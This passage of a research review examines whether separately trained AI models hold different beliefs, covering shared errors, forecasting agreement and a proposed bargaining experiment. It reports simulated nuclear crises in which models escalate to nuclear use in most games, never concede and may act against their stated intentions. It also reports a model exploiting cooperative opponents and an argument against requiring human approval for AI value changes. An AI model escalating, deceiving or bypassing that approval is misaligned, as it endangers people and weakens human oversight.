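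Another safe Pareto improvement would make the failed threat less harmful. Target could adopt a surrogate goal, a new concern it gives slightly more weight than its original one, so that Threatener prefers to threaten the new concern. If Threatener again misjudges Target's estimate and carries out the threat, it destroys something Target's developers never valued. This works only if Target gives in to such threats about as readily as it would have to threats against its original concern.

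DiGiovanni expects advanced systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but thinks early decisions could prevent this. Two systems might each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource before seeing that the other had done the same. The agenda therefore proposes tests for whether current models endorse such commitments. It also warns about the sensible-looking safety rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs had killed everyone who could approve a change, the surviving system could not adopt a surrogate goal before the next threat.

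## Measurements of how far AI models disagree

Different companies train the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, so researchers can test whether separate training produces different beliefs by asking each model the same questions. So far, the models' answers are more alike than the arguments about separate training might suggest. But most of the evidence comes from exam questions, news events and football matches, and very little of it concerns war.

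### Shared mistakes

Two good models will often agree because both know the right answer, so researchers look at how often models agree when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this in two large sets of multiple-choice results. In the first, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. In the second, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

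Models shared more mistakes when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. Accurate models also shared more mistakes with each other, even when their companies and architectures differed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a score that also takes account of how much probability a model gives to each option. It has three steps:

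1. Calculate how often two models would choose the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities.
2. Calculate how often they would do so if they were just as accurate but otherwise independent, with their errors spread evenly over the wrong options.
3. Divide the excess of the first figure over the second by the largest excess possible.

Suppose each question has five options and both models assign the right one a probability of 60% on average. Independent models would agree on the right option 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and on a wrong one 0.4 × 0.4 × 1/4 = 4% of the time, or 40% in total. If the models agree 70% of the time, their score is (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would.

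Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models with extra training to follow instructions, so some of the similarity may come from that training rather than from what the models learned about the world.

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compared models that scored above 60% on a similar exam and found that each pair disagreed on 16% to 38% of the questions. Two models can disagree this often and still share many mistakes, because each may also miss questions that the other gets right.

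These exams are a poor test of priors because each question has a known answer, so when two models choose different options, at least one is wrong. The results still matter for war, because a shared mistake doesn't prevent a deal. If two rivals' models overrate a missile by the same amount, the two sides' estimated chances of winning can still add up to one.

### Similar answers and similar representations

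*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that models are also strikingly alike when they answer open-ended requests. In its main example, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their responses seemed to fall into just two groups. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the responses and did not find two groups. They also objected to the original study's use of answers to unrelated requests as a baseline, because two metaphors about time will naturally resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this, but changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, and they left open whether the hivemind is real.

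In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared internal, statistical representation of the world (*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, 2026). If this is true, advanced AI systems might have similar world models regardless of who built them.

Later tests have made this less certain. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that the usual measures give large networks higher similarity scores just because they are large. After a correction for size, most of the overall convergence disappeared, though the models still tended to agree about which items most resemble each other. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction itself may have removed the convergence.

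Similar representations may not lead to similar forecasts. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that they converged mainly in how they process their input, and much less in the reasoning that follows. Two such models might represent a tank in the same way but disagree about whether it would reach the capital.

### Forecasts of the same events

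Forecasts test priors better than exams do, because nobody knows the answers yet. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) had seven models from seven companies forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup from the same prompts. Each model gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win. The average correlation between two models' forecasts was 0.943.

The models' forecasts were also close in value. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two forecasts that is zero when they are identical, was only 0.0044. A high correlation alone wouldn't show this, since two models' forecasts could correlate highly even if one consistently rated the home team 20 points higher than the other.

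Averaging the seven forecasts improved the Brier score, which measures squared error, by 0.0047. This improvement equals the average squared distance between the individual forecasts and their mean. It implies that two models typically differed by about 6 percentage points on the same outcome.

Suppose two governments relied on models whose estimates of each side's chance of winning a war differed by 6 percentage points, and each used the model that favoured its own side. Their estimates of their own chances would add up to 106%, which would rule out a deal only if their combined losses from fighting were less than 6% of the value of the prize. If they swapped models, the same gap would make a deal easier.

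Models may disagree more about war than about football, because football has a long record of similar matches and published betting odds. The share of the models' explanations that mentioned odds or betting markets was 60 percentage points higher when they could search the web, so some of their agreement may come from reading the same odds.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, asked AI models 113 yes-or-no questions about the news, such as whether Greenland would announce a date for an independence referendum. The researchers, who work at a forecasting company, gave every model the same evidence, which they had collected beforehand. They averaged three answers from each model to reduce the effect of random variation between its answers to the same question.

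GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made similar forecasts. Grok 4's forecasts differed more from theirs than theirs did from each other, but were about as accurate. Of these results, this one looks most like a difference in priors, since the models had the same evidence and none was clearly worse at using it. But 113 questions are too few to measure the differences precisely.

An open model that the researchers had trained specially to forecast also differed from the main group. This is a reason for caution about military systems, because governments might train them on their own secret material, and two such systems could differ more than two general-purpose chatbots do.

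In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) also gave every model the same news and market prices for 1,367 events. They reported generally large differences between the models and concluded that models weigh the same information in fundamentally different ways. Two versions of Llama 4 were 0.43 apart on average, the second-largest distance of any pair.

A distance of 0.43 may sound more dramatic than it is. The usual formula for this kind of distance squares the gap on each possible outcome, adds up the squares and takes the square root. The result could be 0.43 with gaps of about 30 percentage points on each of two outcomes, or about 14 points on each of ten. The events in this study had about 53 outcomes on average.

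Rewording the prompt made little difference to accuracy. But four of the five models Yang and colleagues tested became better calibrated when they asked for both the probability that something would happen and the probability that it would not, and combined the answers. They take this as a sign that models are too confident that the answer to a question is yes. If so, two governments could both become too optimistic by consulting the *same* model, because each would ask whether its own side will win. For example, if the odds were even and the model added 10 percentage points to the probability of "yes", each government would get a 60% estimate of its own chance of winning.

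*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. This probably overstates how alike the models' beliefs are, because an error is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Three models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

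*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) provides some evidence that models have their own ways of reading a text. It had models from seven providers score the same company earnings calls. Investors and analysts did not disagree more after calls on which the models disagreed, so the models' disagreement doesn't seem to come mainly from ambiguity in the calls. It could reflect different priors or simply different mistakes.

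### Whether models learn from each other

In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), models saw each other's forecasts and could then revise their own once. This made forecasts more accurate in groups of different models but not in groups of three copies of the same model. The improvement was statistically significant only when all the models started with the same information.

Better accuracy does not show that the models learned from each other's arguments, because moving toward each other's forecasts can improve their average score by itself. Suppose one model gives an event an 80% chance, another gives it 60%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16, an average of 0.10. If both had moved to 70%, each would have had a squared error of 0.09. This effect would do little for copies that already agree.

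*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) cites a proof by Choi, Zhu and Li that, in one model of belief, debate between agents with identical inputs does not make them more correct on average. This is compatible with the experiment. In the example, the models' scores improve when they conform, but the average probability they give to the truth stays at 70%.

Researchers could distinguish learning from conformity by showing a model a made-up forecast with no reasons attached. If the model shifted its own forecast as far towards this one as towards a genuine, well-argued one, it would be conforming. Two rivals that conformed to each other might reach a deal even if neither had learned anything.

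### Simulated nuclear crises

The forecasting models did not represent a side. In a lawsuit experiment with people who had all read the same file, being on opposing sides was enough to make their predictions diverge. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play the opposing leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

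Each turn had three phases. A model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move, then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions of them.

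One side or the other used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some concession.

| Model | Average error in predicting the opponent's move | Overall tendency | Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Games won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | Overestimated aggression by 6 | 86% | 67% |
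| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | Underestimated aggression by 43 | 64% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | Overestimated aggression by 55 | 79% | 33% |

Claude predicted its opponents best and reached the nuclear level most often. If misjudging the opponent were the main cause of escalation, the worst forecasters should have escalated most. Payne suggests that Gemini's aggression may have come from overestimating the threat it faced. This is plausible, but a comparison of three models can't settle the question.

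The games between copies of the same model are more informative because both players have the same training. Two copies of Claude reached the nuclear level by turn 4, and their game was over by turn 7. Different training cannot explain why they fought, although their briefings did differ. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each model played itself only once.

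Misjudgement seems to have mattered more for who lost. GPT-5.2 won none of its games against other models without a deadline, but 75% of those with one. Its opponents had often taken its earlier restraint to mean that it would not strike. In one game, Gemini expected a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes, which a simulated accident then turned into all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 did not escalate out of optimism. In another game, it justified using nuclear weapons by writing that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat."

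The rules and prompts also encouraged escalation. Territory went to whichever side took the more aggressive action, and the models could not propose dividing it. The models were told in one scenario that backing down would make allies defect, and in another that the side with less territory at the deadline would lose everything. Even a model with perfectly accurate beliefs might have escalated under these conditions.

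The simulation provides little evidence about priors because the two sides had different information. They received different briefings, and when an accident made a move more aggressive than intended, only the side responsible knew. The models also predicted each other's moves rather than giving their own odds of victory, so nobody can calculate whether they were mutually optimistic.

The games do suggest that models behave differently in a conflict. Payne cites an earlier study with Alloui-Cros of nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this left them worse off. Training may have given these models different goals or attitudes to risk rather than different beliefs about what would happen.

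### A test with the same military facts

None of these studies gives two models the same military file, records each one's odds of victory and then lets them bargain. Such an experiment could work as follows:

1. Researchers write a file on a fictional war, covering both armies, their weapons and the terrain. A computer simulation that the models cannot see will decide who wins.
2. Each model reads the file and estimates the chances before it has a side. The researchers repeat the question many times in different words, asking half the time whether A will win and half the time whether B will.
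3. The researchers assign sides at random, tell both models that they have read the same file, and privately ask for their estimates again.
4. The models negotiate over a prize worth 100 points. If they fail, the simulation decides the war, and each side loses 20 points.
5. In some runs, the models exchange forecasts and reasons before they negotiate, and the researchers ask for their estimates once more.

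The researchers could also offer each model a choice between a bet on the war and a lottery with known odds, to check whether it acts on the probability it states. Different comparisons would isolate different causes of disagreement.

| Comparison | What a gap would reveal |
| --- | --- |
| One model answering the same question repeatedly | Sampling noise |
| One model answering differently worded questions | The effect of the prompt |
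| One model before and after it learns its side | Bias from its role |
| Models from different developers, before they have sides | Differences that come from training |
| Two models whose training differed only in the random seed | Differences that no information explains |

The last comparison is the strictest because Fey and Ramsay could count different training data as different information, but not a different random seed. Researchers would probably have to use small models because of the cost.

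With these costs, no deal is possible when the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 140%. The worry about different priors would gain support if pairs of models from different developers often exceeded that threshold, even after researchers averaged out noise and the effects of wording, and if they failed to reach deals more often than pairs of copies. The disagreement should also persist after the models exchange reasons and each lists the weaknesses in its own case, a step that helped human negotiators. If listing weaknesses removed the disagreement, the models had probably overlooked something.

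A typical gap of 6 points, as in the football forecasts, would count against the worry, because it would shrink the range of possible deals from 40 points to 34 at worst. If the gap appeared only after the models learned their sides, the cause would be bias. If copies of the same model fought as often as different models did, the problem would probably be how models bargain.

Deals would also need careful interpretation. A model that estimates its chance of winning at 75% values war at 55, so it should refuse an even split. If it accepts one anyway, it may do so because its developer trained it to be agreeable. A government that wanted a tougher negotiator could train that habit away without changing the model's estimate of its chances.
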